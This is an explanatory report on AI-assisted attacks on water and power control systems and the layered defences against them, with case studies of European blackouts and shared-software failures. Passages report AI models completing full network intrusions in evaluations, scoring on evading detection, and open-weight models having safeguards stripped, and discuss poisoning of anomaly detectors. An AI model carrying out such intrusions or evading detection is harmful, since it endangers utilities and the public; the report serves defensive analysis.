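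The lack of defenders may matter more than the other caveats. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, and models seem to have improved faster at breaking in than at avoiding notice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in all its network attack tasks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed against fully hardened targets, however, and scored only 52 per cent for evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for the older model.

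Safeguards offer only temporary protection, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautions that these results do not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

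### Has the skill barrier gone?

People who study these attacks disagree about what AI has changed. Some think it removes the need for specialist knowledge. Help Net Security argues that attackers have rarely wrecked industrial plants because learning how takes years in an industry, and that this knowledge gap begins to close with Monterrey. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Security experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) also think AI makes specialised operational technology (OT) much easier to attack.

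Dragos takes the other view, that AI speeds up known methods against systems that were already weakly protected. The Siemens advisory fits this view, since it describes attackers exploiting known flaws in exposed controllers. The July attacks on American water systems also needed little skill, with or without AI. Many industrial devices are reachable from the internet, and *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that their number was still rising in October, despite the year's attacks and warnings.

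The disagreement is easier to judge if "skill" is broken into parts. Suppose an attacker wants to cut off water to the town with the hilltop tank. The attacker has to recognise the utility's control equipment, get into it, and write commands that the PLC accepts. The attacker also has to know the particular plant: how long the water in the tank will last, whether there is a second pump, and what the crew will do when the level falls.

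Monterrey is good evidence that a model can do the recognising. The Siemens advisory and Forescout's experiment suggest that AI helps with the code, though in Forescout's case not reliably. In Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen tests, models completed an entire attack in a simulation or a laboratory. There is little public evidence that AI can supply knowledge of a particular plant. The history of control-system attacks gives reasons to doubt Proctor's claim that the second half of an attack is "cheap" once reconnaissance is complete. The Triton intruders had reached the safety controllers of a real plant and still probably shut it down by mistake.

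Dragos's judgement may also be going out of date. The intruder in Monterrey used Claude and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the models that solved Cooling Tower and Zero Energy came later. The real attacks so far support the view that AI speeds up known methods. The laboratory results suggest that attackers now also need less specialist knowledge, so it would be unwise to plan a plant's defence on the assumption that they will lack it.

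AI creates a serious problem for OT just by making attackers faster, even if they learn no new methods, because OT owners patch slowly. Suppose a manufacturer announces a flaw and a utility can't install the fix until its next planned shutdown, 60 days later. If attackers need 45 days to write a working script, the utility is vulnerable to it for 15 days. If AI cuts their work to one day, the utility is vulnerable for 59 days, almost four times as long.

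### Faster defence and hurried patches

Defenders can use the same models. According to Alspach, OT has been too specialised to attract as much attention as IT security, and AI could make some of that scarce expertise available to utilities. The survey that found the gateway in Monterrey would have been just as useful to the utility's own staff if they had run it first. AISI notes that defenders have already reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities.

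There is some evidence that defences can work against AI attackers. Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models and reported that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 per cent, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. But the company was expanding its line of AI security products at the time, so it had a commercial interest in both the threat and the remedy it was measuring. An attacker who knew the countermeasures might also find a way around them.

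Using AI to examine a working plant risks disrupting it. Sabin points out that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack may disrupt them. A defender's tool can send such traffic too. Forescout's disabled controller was on a test bench, but the same mistake at a pump station could cut off the water.

Finding flaws faster also helps only if owners can fix them safely. Bank executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that rushed patches for flaws found by AI may have caused some of the office-computing outages of November 2026. No comparable outage in a power or water system is publicly known, but a rushed patch could cause one there too.

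For example, a utility might have 50 controllers and update each of them four times a year. If one update in 500 stops a controller, the utility can expect a stoppage every two and a half years. If newly discovered flaws push it to 20 rounds of updates a year, it can expect two stoppages a year. If the staff also cut back on testing to keep up, and one update in 100 stops a controller, it can expect ten a year, which could be more than attackers would have caused.

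The Siemens advisory tells owners to install critical patches as soon as possible, but also to test every update away from the live plant first. A large company with spare controllers and a test laboratory can do both, but a town with two public works employees may have only one controller, which it can't use for testing because it is running the pump.

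## What limits the harm when a component fails or is attacked?

Engineers assume that any single component can fail, so they install several protections to keep a bad command from causing damage such as a burst pipe. Most of these protections are older than machine learning. They work the same way whether the command comes from a poorly trained model, an intruder or a typing mistake, so nobody has to diagnose the cause first.

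### A request for too much pressure

Suppose the town with the hilltop tank also has a pump that supplies a low-lying district directly. A learned controller sends the PLC a set point for the pressure in the district's main, usually between 4 and 5 bar. One evening it sends a set point of 9 bar, which could burst the older pipes.

**Command limits.** Engineers can program a permitted range of water pressure, such as 3 to 6 bar, into a programmable logic controller (PLC). If the learned controller requests 9 bar, the PLC can either lower the request to 6 or reject it and keep the last valid set point. Rejecting it and raising an alarm is usually safer, because the request is almost certainly a mistake and lowering it would still give the district the highest permitted pressure. Engineers can also limit how fast the set point changes, because sudden changes in flow send damaging pressure waves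 through pipes. The limits need to be in equipment that the learned controller cannot reprogram. If one computer runs both the model and the limits, an intruder who takes it over can disable both.

An independent safety system can limit the harm when the normal controls fail. Suppose somebody typed 60 bar instead of 6 as the PLC's upper pressure limit during maintenance. The PLC accepts a request for too much pressure, and the pressure climbs. At 8 bar, a safety instrumented system cuts power to the motor. A small waterworks might use a simple pressure switch for this. The safety system responds only to the measured pressure, so it works no matter who or what sent the command. But it needs its own sensor, because a shared sensor stuck at 5 bar would disable both the normal control and the shutdown.

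Shutting down can also cause harm, because in water and electricity systems an emergency shutdown can itself be an outage. A chemical reactor is usually safer when it stops, but when this pump stops, the district loses pressure and untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

A backup controller can keep water flowing if a machine-learning controller malfunctions. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed this design, called simplex, in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify, and a switch between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

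The switch has to act while the simple controller still has time to recover. For the pump, the rule could be

switch if p + r × (t₁ + t₂) ≥ 8

where p is the pressure now, r is the fastest it can rise, t₁ is the time between checks, and t₂ is the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise. If the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar per second, the switch checks it every second, and the simple controller needs 5 seconds, the switch must act at 7.4 bar. The simple controller then brings the pressure back to a fixed 4.5 bar, and the safety system never has to stop the pump.

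If the simple controller needed 30 seconds, the switch would have to act at 4.9 bar, within the normal range, so it would often take control from the learned controller unnecessarily. The guarantee also depends on r, the fastest pressure rise the engineers assumed. If a valve slams shut and the pressure rises faster than that, the switch may act too late. On a large grid, with thousands of flows and voltages, it is much harder to calculate the region from which a simple controller can always recover.

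**One-way data flow.** The town could instead keep the model outside the plant and send it readings through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light transmitter on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side. The model can calculate that 9 bar would be best, but it cannot send that setting to the PLC. An employee reads the recommendation and decides whether to enter it.

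This protects strongly against commands from outside, but it also means that a model outside the plant can only advise operators, not control equipment. A model that has to adjust a pump every few seconds must run inside the plant. Its updates still have to be brought in, often on a USB stick, which is probably how Stuxnet reached Natanz.

Staff who no longer trust the automatic controls can turn the switch at the pump station to "local" and run the pump manually, using a mechanical pressure gauge. This works only if someone notices the problem, can get to the station and knows what pressure the district needs.

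### The errors that pass

Now suppose the learned controller asks for 5.8 bar all night, when demand is low and 4 would be enough.

| Layer | Request for 9 bar | Request for 5.8 bar all night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command limit of 3–6 bar | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Simple controller, from 7.4 bar | Takes over if the command limit fails | Stays inactive |
| Safety system, from 8 bar | Stops the pump if both of the above fail | Stays inactive |
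| One-way link, with the model outside | Keeps the request from the PLC; an employee sees it | Keeps the request from the PLC; an employee may enter it |
| Manual operation | The crew can hold a safe pressure | The crew has no obvious reason to step in |

In many water networks, leakage rises roughly in proportion to pressure. The town would then lose about 45 per cent more water through leaks each night, and its pipes would wear out faster. No alarm would sound, because every layer would be working as designed.

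The command limit would also allow a request for 3 bar during a large fire, when the fire crews might need 5. It would allow a set point that swings between 3.5 and 5.5 bar all day, unless the engineers had limited the rate of change. False readings can also get past the limit. If an intruder makes the main sensor read 2 bar too low, a request for 5.5 bar produces 7.5 in the pipe. The simple controller could detect this only by using a different sensor.

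Narrower limits would catch more of these errors but also reduce the model's benefit. If the PLC accepted only 4.4 to 4.6 bar, the learned controller could do little harm but would also save little energy. Limits that vary with the time of day or the measured flow are a reasonable compromise, though engineers then have more rules to write and test. To catch the remaining errors, operators need to check results, for example by comparing each night's leakage with last month's.

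### The joint guidance of December 2025

The main official advice on AI in control systems includes several of these layers. CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 3 December 2025. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, and has four principles.

1. **Understand AI.** Owners should learn how models fail and agree with suppliers who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. They should also train staff to check a model's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.
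2. **Consider whether OT needs it.** Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime, and requires that collecting the data use no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Senior managers, engineers and security staff should share the oversight. They should test a model on separate equipment before it goes near the live plant, and set thresholds for returning to a system without AI.
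4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Owners should list every AI component, record its inputs and outputs, define safe operating limits, and plan how to bypass or replace the model when it fails.

Under the second principle, the agencies want contracts to require vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a model can give improper advice, and to let the operator control whether AI features are on. They also suggest asking whether the product works without a permanent internet connection. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get all this from a large manufacturer.

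The agencies prefer to push data out of OT to a separate AI system that has no permanent way back in. NSA (2025), announcing the guidance, recommends this "where appropriate", which leaves room for models that have to run inside the plant. The guidance describes controllers that already run small trained models for tasks such as load balancing, but it places language models mostly in business networks, working on exported data.

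The agencies also call for a human in the loop, meaning a person takes part in important decisions, and they want owners to limit AI's active control without one. They are firmest on safety decisions, for which they say AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" be used, because it may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible answers. By this standard, a language model should not decide whether the town's pump shuts down at 8 bar.

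The advice is sensible, but owners have to supply most of the numbers themselves. The guidance creates no legal duties, and the agencies admit that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They also say it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. Several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance, although its preference for simpler technology does little to help them sell AI.

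### Zero trust, adapted to old equipment

Traditional network security tends to trust anything already inside the network. Zero trust instead requires checks on each user and device, and assumes that a break-in has already happened. On 29 April 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which explains how to apply the idea to industrial equipment. They wrote it mainly for federal organisations, and they consider a blanket transfer of methods from office networks "neither reasonable nor feasible".

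The guide advises owners to begin by listing all their equipment. One of its most important protections is dividing the network into zones that can each keep running alone. Firewalls or data diodes control what passes between zones, and safety systems sit in a different zone from the ordinary controls. Anyone connecting from outside has to go through a single guarded computer, called a jump host, and prove their identity in at least two ways. A vendor might get access only for a two-hour maintenance window.

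CISA also recommends permissions for individual data points in a PLC, which suits a learned controller. The town could let its model write the pressure set point and read the flow, but not change the 6-bar limit or anything in the safety system. An intruder who took over the model could then request only pressures between 3 and 6 bar.

The guide also relaxes some office security rules. Staff need emergency accounts that work when the normal login doesn't, with close monitoring to prevent misuse. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, often matter more than encryption, which hides its contents. Encryption can slow urgent messages, and an expired certificate could stop the plant. Making the equipment list also needs care, because an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline.

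If an intruder reaches the safety network, CISA suggests that the owner consider shutting the process down, which limits the damage to lost money. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering computer, the plant may be able to keep running. A small utility would probably benefit more from deciding in advance when to shut down than from another monitoring product.

Older equipment often can't support these measures, so the guide allows substitutes such as a locked cabinet or closer monitoring of the surrounding network. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, who calls similar recommendations from an industry coalition great advice that came 15 or 20 years late. He doubts that such advice reflects real plants and says that some old systems cannot even be isolated without serious operational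 problems. That is a fair objection to a rapid overhaul, but it doesn't apply to every measure. Removing a forgotten cellular modem from a pump station, for example, is much easier than replacing the controller behind it.

### How well do defences for the models work?

Owners can also try to make the model itself harder to deceive. In adversarial training, developers add manipulated examples to the training data, with the correct answers attached. The usual goal is to find model settings θ that solve

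minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(model(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a set of readings, y is the correct answer, and δ is a change no larger than a limit the developers choose. The inner step searches for the most misleading change, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. Developers repeat both steps many times, so training takes much longer than usual.

Enlarging the training set by about 27 per cent with artificial examples improved detection on the Singapore water data, but an attacker who adapts to the defence is a harder test. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that adversarial training leaves the model fixed once it is in service, so an attacker can keep probing it and design new false readings around it. They say the same of filtering the inputs and of hiding the information that attackers use to calculate their changes. They give no success rates, so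 it is unknown how much these defences would help on a real grid.

Physics-based checks slightly improved detection of simulated attacks, but on the WADI testbed they covered only 3 of 14 attacks because it lacks some meters. Better coverage there would require buying and maintaining more meters.

A defence that keeps changing is more promising than a fixed one against an attacker who learns. Rotating the detectors while varying the lines' electrical properties did best in simulation. Varying these properties costs money because it moves power away from the cheapest routes. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that combining the two methods lets the operator use fewer detectors, less adversarial training and smaller changes to the lines.

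An owner can protect a detector during retraining by choosing a type that a few bad records barely affect. Ozbek and colleagues measured the trade-offs. The table shows how many attacks each detector missed after training on clean data, its largest drop in F1 when the training data was contaminated, and how long training took.

| Detector | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest F1 loss | Training time |
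| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | 20% | 0.442 | 140 seconds |
| Autoencoder | 20% | 0.302 | 117 seconds |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 0.648 | 264 seconds |
| One-class SVM | 29% | 0.068 | 17 seconds |
| PCA | 31% | 0.045 | 1.5 seconds |
| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.000 | 4.5 seconds |

Computing time is a minor cost. Even the search for the best LSTM design, which covered 216 versions, would take only about eight hours on one powerful graphics processor if each version took 140 seconds. The real cost of choosing PCA is that it misses about 31 per cent of attack readings when nobody has contaminated the data, compared with about 20 per cent for the LSTM. (The comparison is approximate, because the LSTM judges 30 readings at a time.)

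Which one to choose depends on how far the owner trusts the archive. If q is the chance that it contains attack data, and contamination always causes the largest loss, the expected F1 scores are

LSTM: 0.881 − 0.442q

PCA: 0.813 − 0.045q

The LSTM and PCA perform equally well on average when q, the chance of contamination, is about 0.17. A utility would do better with the LSTM if it estimates a lower chance, and with PCA if it estimates a higher one. It could also run both and investigate when they disagree, but that would mean more alarms.

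Before installing a retrained detector, staff can test it on a fixed set of old attacks and normal readings that they store offline. If the new version misses attacks that the old one caught, they keep the old one. This safeguard needs no additional model, but it would expose slow poisoning only if the stored examples include something similar to the planned attack.

### A human in the loop, with three seconds to decide

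A human in the loop can limit harm only if that person has time to act. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

On a power grid, the available time follows from a standard formula. Just after a power station fails, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power, S the capacity of the generators still running, and H the number of seconds for which their spinning mass could supply full power. Take a 50 Hz island grid with S at 30,000 MW and H at 4 seconds. If it loses 1,500 MW, the frequency falls by about 0.31 Hz per second. Without any automatic response, it would reach 49 Hz, a common level for starting to disconnect customers, in 3.2 seconds. An operator could barely read the alarm in that time, let alone approve a model's proposal for the grid's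 batteries.

The town's pump allows slightly more time, because pressure rising at 0.1 bar per second takes 35 seconds to go from 4.5 to 8 bar. But if SCADA collects readings once a minute, the safety system may stop the pump before the operator's screen shows any change.

| Decision | Time available | Useful role for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery response to falling frequency | About 3 seconds | Set the limits beforehand |
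| Rising pressure in the district main | About 35 seconds | Set the limits, then investigate |
| Grid switching in five-minute steps | Minutes | Approve or reject |
| Replacing a worn transformer | Days or weeks | Decide, with advice from the model |

Even five minutes between proposals may be too short for real supervision. If a program proposes an action every five minutes, an operator must approve or reject 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If 99 per cent of them are good, the operator sees about one bad proposal per shift among 95 good ones. Because of automation bias, operators will probably approve some of the bad ones.

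For fast processes, people have to act earlier. They can choose the permitted range, approve each new version of the model, and decide when it may resume control after a fault. The PLC can also sort requests by risk. For the district main, the model might set any pressure from 3.5 to 5 bar by itself and need an operator's approval for 5 to 6, while the PLC rejects anything higher. If the operator doesn't answer, the pressure stays where it is, which is usually harmless. With a grid battery, doing nothing while the frequency falls may black out part of the grid, so the battery needs a verified automatic response whether or not it also has a learned one.

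### Can the crew really run it by hand?

All of these layers eventually rely on people being able to run the process without its usual controls. The best recent evidence on whether they can is a SANS Institute survey of 696 industrial security practitioners. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15 per cent thought their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours. A further 34 per cent said they could partially do so, and 40 per cent did not know.

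Because some respondents answered "don't know", the share of respondents' plants that are fully capable could be anywhere from 15 to 55 per cent, assuming the others judged correctly. The figures are opinions, and SANS and the survey's sponsors have products to sell. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, lists seven sponsors, several of which make tools for monitoring industrial networks. Still, not knowing is a practical problem, because the crew would have to find out during an emergency.

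Earlier surveys look more encouraging. In *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management*, Parsons (2025) found that 61 per cent of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate without their usual control screens. In a broader 2023 survey by SANS Institute, 56 per cent of respondents had a plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it. These results don't necessarily conflict with the 15 per cent, since neither question set a minimum of 48 hours, and some crews may be able to run a plant by hand only for shorter periods.

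Staffing alone can explain the difference. Keeping one person at a pump station around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. A utility with 32 stations, like Watts Bar, would need more than 130 people to staff them all. Occasional visits would be enough for most stations, but not for a process that needs constant adjustment. Braham's two employees ran their plant by hand for more than a week after the July attack, but they had only one small plant to run.

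Recovery often takes much longer than 48 hours. Hinton reports that in 31 per cent of ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the facility or an affected system was down for eight to 30 days. In another 11 per cent it was down for one to three months. A plant that needs the affected system to run normally, and can operate by hand for only two days, would therefore run out of time in at least four out of ten such incidents.

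Security leaders seem much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue after a complete compromise of the office network, 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent for a time on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, although Zorz presents the results as a gap between leaders and their engineers. A plant could keep running after losing its office network, as the leaders expect, and still be unable to run for two days without SCADA. SANS did not publish how many leaders replied.

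The leaders' drills give a better reason to doubt their confidence. The leaders said 83 per cent of their exercises required office security staff to attend, but only 58 per cent required plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to turn the valves. Experience is also concentrated in a few people. In the main survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

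Practice may help organisations recover faster. Among those that tested their plans at least once a year and included control systems in their recovery planning, 46 per cent expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These are predictions, and well-funded organisations may both test more and be better prepared in other ways. A utility can get better evidence about itself by running one station by hand for a full shift, then for a weekend, and recording when the staff need help. The trial should include the night shift and leave out the most experienced operator.

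## How does a failure or attack in one country reach another?

A failure or attack in one country's infrastructure can reach another physically, through the power lines, gas pipes and rivers that cross the border. It can also spread through shared technology, when plants in several countries depend on the same controller maker, cloud service, AI model or software update. Problems in shared technology can affect many places at once, including distant countries with no physical connection to the first.

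### How one lost line affects the neighbours

When a German wind farm sells power to a Dutch buyer, the power spreads over every available path regardless of the contract, and some may cross a third country. If a line switches off, the power it carried moves almost instantly to the remaining lines.

Suppose three similar lines carry 1,200 MW from one country to another, with 400 MW on each line and a limit of 500 MW per line. If one fails, the other two carry 600 MW each. The overloaded lines take time to heat up and sag, so operators may have several minutes to reduce the flow. If they are too slow, a second line touches a tree or its relay disconnects it. The third line then has to carry all 1,200 MW and switches off almost at once. The N-1 rule would have prevented this by capping the total at 1,000 MW before the first line failed.

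After the last line between the two countries opens, the importing country is 1,200 MW short and its frequency falls, while the exporting country has a surplus and its frequency rises. Relays disconnect customers in the importing country, and generators may shut down in the exporting one. All this equipment responds to local current, voltage and frequency, regardless of the original cause or where the border is.

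### The ship and the split of 4 November 2006

The shipyard Meyerwerft wanted to move a new cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, down the river Ems in northern Germany, under a high-voltage line owned by the grid operator E.ON Netz. E.ON agreed to switch the line off at 1 a.m. on 5 November. It told its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, and all three checked that their grids could run safely without it. They also reduced how much power traders could send across the Dutch border that night.

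On 3 November the shipyard asked to move the ship three hours earlier. According to UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report by the association of continental Europe's grid operators, E.ON agreed provisionally but didn't tell its neighbours until 7 p.m. the next day. By then the auction rules no longer allowed a cut in trade for that evening. Just before the switching, E.ON's staff assumed, without calculating, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule.

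| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:38–21:39 | E.ON switches off both circuits over the river. The flow on another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, rises by more than 600 MW |
| 21:41 | RWE tells E.ON that its safety limit for that line is 1,795 amperes |
| 22:05–22:07 | The flow rises by another 100 MW and passes the limit |
| 22:08 | RWE asks E.ON to act urgently |
| 22:10:11 | E.ON joins two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting the current to fall by 80 amperes. It rises by 67 |
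| 22:10:13 | The line disconnects automatically |
| 22:10:28 | A cascade of further disconnections has split the grid in three |

The overloaded line linked the grids of E.ON and RWE, and each company had set the protection at its own end. E.ON's end would disconnect at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON said its dispatchers didn't know the lower figure. RWE said it had supplied the settings, most recently in 2003, and had mentioned them by phone that evening.

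Joining busbars is a kind of action that machine-learning controllers are trained to take in the grid competitions. E.ON's dispatchers chose it in a hurry, relying on experience. When investigators later simulated it, the current rose, so the dispatchers would probably have seen the danger if they had run a calculation first.

| Part of the grid | Balance after the split | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
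| West, from Portugal to western Germany | About 8,900 MW short | Fell to about 49 Hz |
| North-east | A surplus of similar size | Rose to about 51.4 Hz |
| South-east | About 800 MW short | Fell to about 49.7 Hz |

The western area had lost only about 5 per cent of its supply, but its frequency fell to 49 Hz within eight seconds. Many small generators then disconnected, which made the shortage worse. Technical standards usually required wind farms and small heat-and-power plants to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz, and about 60 per cent of the area's wind generation disconnected just after the drop. In all, about 10,900 MW of generation switched off, more than the split itself had removed. To save the rest of the system, operators and automatic relays disconnected customers using about 17,000 MW and pumps using 1,600 MW.

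More than 15 million households lost power, some over a thousand kilometres from the river. Operators reconnected the three areas after 38 minutes and restored normal supply in under two hours. UCTE concluded that the main causes were E.ON's failure to meet the N-1 rule on its grid after the switching and insufficient coordination between operators.

### Italy, Croatia and Iberia

Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 developed more slowly at first. At 3:01 a.m. a Swiss line touched a tree and switched off, which overloaded a second Swiss line. According to UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the second line could safely carry that overload for about 15 minutes. The Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome after ten minutes and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. Italy did so within another ten, but it wasn't enough. At 3:25 the second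 line also hit a tree. Twelve seconds later Italy was cut off from the rest of the European grid, and two and a half minutes after that its own grid collapsed. Sicily did not have full power again until 9:40 p.m.

The investigators disagreed about whether the Swiss grid had met the N-1 rule before the first failure. UCTE said it had, if help from outside Switzerland was counted. Italy was running about 3,500 MW of pumps at hydroelectric stations, and switching them off would have relieved the lines. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, rejected this in their *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) because Italy's operator said it had never agreed to provide such help. The regulators have the better argument, because a grid that is safe only when a neighbour reacts in time needs a firm agreement with that neighbour. In its one phone call to Italy, the Swiss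 operator didn't ask for the pumps to be switched off, though this was on its own checklist. The regulators had no data from the Swiss companies, which refused to supply any.

The split of the continental European grid on 8 January 2021 began in a Croatian substation, where an overload disconnected a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two busbars. Croatia's operator had sent its regional coordinator a model that treated the two busbars as a single point. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) explains that the automatic security analysis therefore could not include the coupler. An N-1 check can only test the loss of equipment that is in the model. A machine-learning surrogate trained on the same model would also have left out the coupler.

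Within seconds the grid had split in two, with a shortage of 5,800 MW in the north-west and an equal surplus in the south-east. The frequency fell by 0.06 Hz per second in the north-west and rose by 0.3 Hz per second in the south-east. By the formula for the island grid and its batteries, the south-eastern generators held only about a fifth as much energy in their spinning mass, so the same imbalance moved their frequency five times as fast. A large grid absorbs a shock that would badly disturb a small one, which is a strong argument for connecting countries even though the connections also spread failures. Factories in France and Italy with contracts for such emergencies cut their demand by about 1,700 MW, and the Nordic grid supplied up to 535 MW through direct-current cables. Hardly any other customers lost power.

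The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage. Many generators help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but they disconnect to protect themselves if the voltage climbs too high. When one disconnects, the voltage rises further and can cause another to disconnect. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Spain lost 355 MW of generation near Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Automatic relays cut off customers, as they had in 2006, but cutting off customers counters falling frequency and could not stop the overvoltage. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

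In the Iberian blackout, all of mainland Portugal lost power along with Spain, although Portugal had lost no generators before 12:33:18. France lost supply only briefly, in a small area at the border, and the rest of Europe was unaffected. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said more cross-border lines would not have helped, as quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the blackout to several interacting causes, including weak voltage control and improper disconnections.

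None of these four disturbances was a cyberattack or an AI failure. UCTE ruled out a cyberattack in Italy in 2003, and the investigations of 2006 and 2021 traced the splits to overloaded equipment and operators' decisions. The Government of Spain (2025) had more than 75 people search for an intrusion, and they found no evidence that one caused the disturbance. They did find badly configured security measures that could expose networks in future.

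Judging by these cases, disconnecting one line is rarely enough for an attacker, because operators plan for that. The attacker would have to strike when the grid was already close to a limit, or use false data to hide an overload from the operators so they didn't act. In 2003 and 2006, honest misunderstandings about a limit had much the same effect.

### Gas and rivers

A failure in one country's gas supply can cause blackouts in another country that imports the gas. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, frozen pipelines and wells cut the supply of gas to northern Mexico, whose power stations depend on it, and about 4.7 million Mexican customers lost electricity. The Texan and Mexican power grids have only small connections to each other, so no one could have seen this danger from a map of power lines.

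Harm spreads more slowly by river. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel in November 1986, water used to fight the fire washed pesticides into the Rhine, and waterworks downstream in Germany and the Netherlands stopped taking water from the river. The pollution took days to reach the Dutch border, which left time for a warning. In 2006, grid operators had 15 seconds between the first automatic disconnection and the grid's split. Neither the gas shortage nor the river pollution involved an attack or AI.

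### Why shared faults defeat the N-1 rule

The N-1 rule works because independent failures rarely coincide. Suppose 20 wind farms in five countries produce 200 MW each, and a control fault disables each one on one day in 1,000. The table compares two extreme cases, one in which the faults are independent and one in which all 20 farms use the same controller software and every fault affects all of them.

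| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given farm is out | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Average power lost | 4 MW | 4 MW |
| Two or more farms are out | About 1 day in 5,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| All 4,000 MW are out | Practically never | 1 day in 1,000 |

An engineer cannot distinguish the two cases by looking at any one farm's record. The grid also passes an N-1 simulation that removes one farm at a time in both cases, because it can easily withstand the loss of 200 MW. But the shared fault removes 4,000 MW, which is more than the sudden loss of 3,000 MW for which continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves.

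Real equipment lies somewhere in between. If p is the chance that a farm is out and β is the fraction of faults that all farms share, then

chance of losing all farms ≈ β × p

With β at only 5 per cent, the grid would lose all 20 farms on one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. If the faults were independent, such a loss would never happen in practice.

Grid operators could plan for the failure of every controller from one maker as a single event. They would have to pay for reserves to cover it, and they would need to know where each maker's equipment is installed. In 2006 most of them could not see the live output of generators on local distribution networks. The wind farms that disconnected that night had a shared fault of this kind, because their common threshold had the same effect as a common software error.

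### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-measured example of a shared fault comes from office computing. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that watches Windows computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a routine update to the program's detection rules. The update used 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have. Because the program runs at the deepest level of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, which often crashed again whenever it restarted. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because of a bug in the checker.

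CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The incident was neither an attack nor a failure of machine learning, but Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres on several continents. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Technicians had to repair many machines one at a time, often by hand, and the company needed about ten days to get about 99 per cent of them running again.

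No major blackout followed. Most PLCs don't run Windows, so a pump or breaker could carry on even if the operator's screen went dark.

A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of its customers' computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. A delay leaves customers exposed to new attacks, but few updates are so urgent that an hour matters.

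An attack on a shared service has already affected energy equipment in another country. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on a network owned by the American company Viasat. The EU, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia. The German manufacturer Enercon used the same network to monitor wind turbines, and lost remote contact with about 5,800 of them in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11,000 megawatts (MW). The turbines kept generating under their own automatic controls. If they had needed a signal from a remote server to run, the attack could have cut off far more than the 3,000 MW that Europe's reserves cover.

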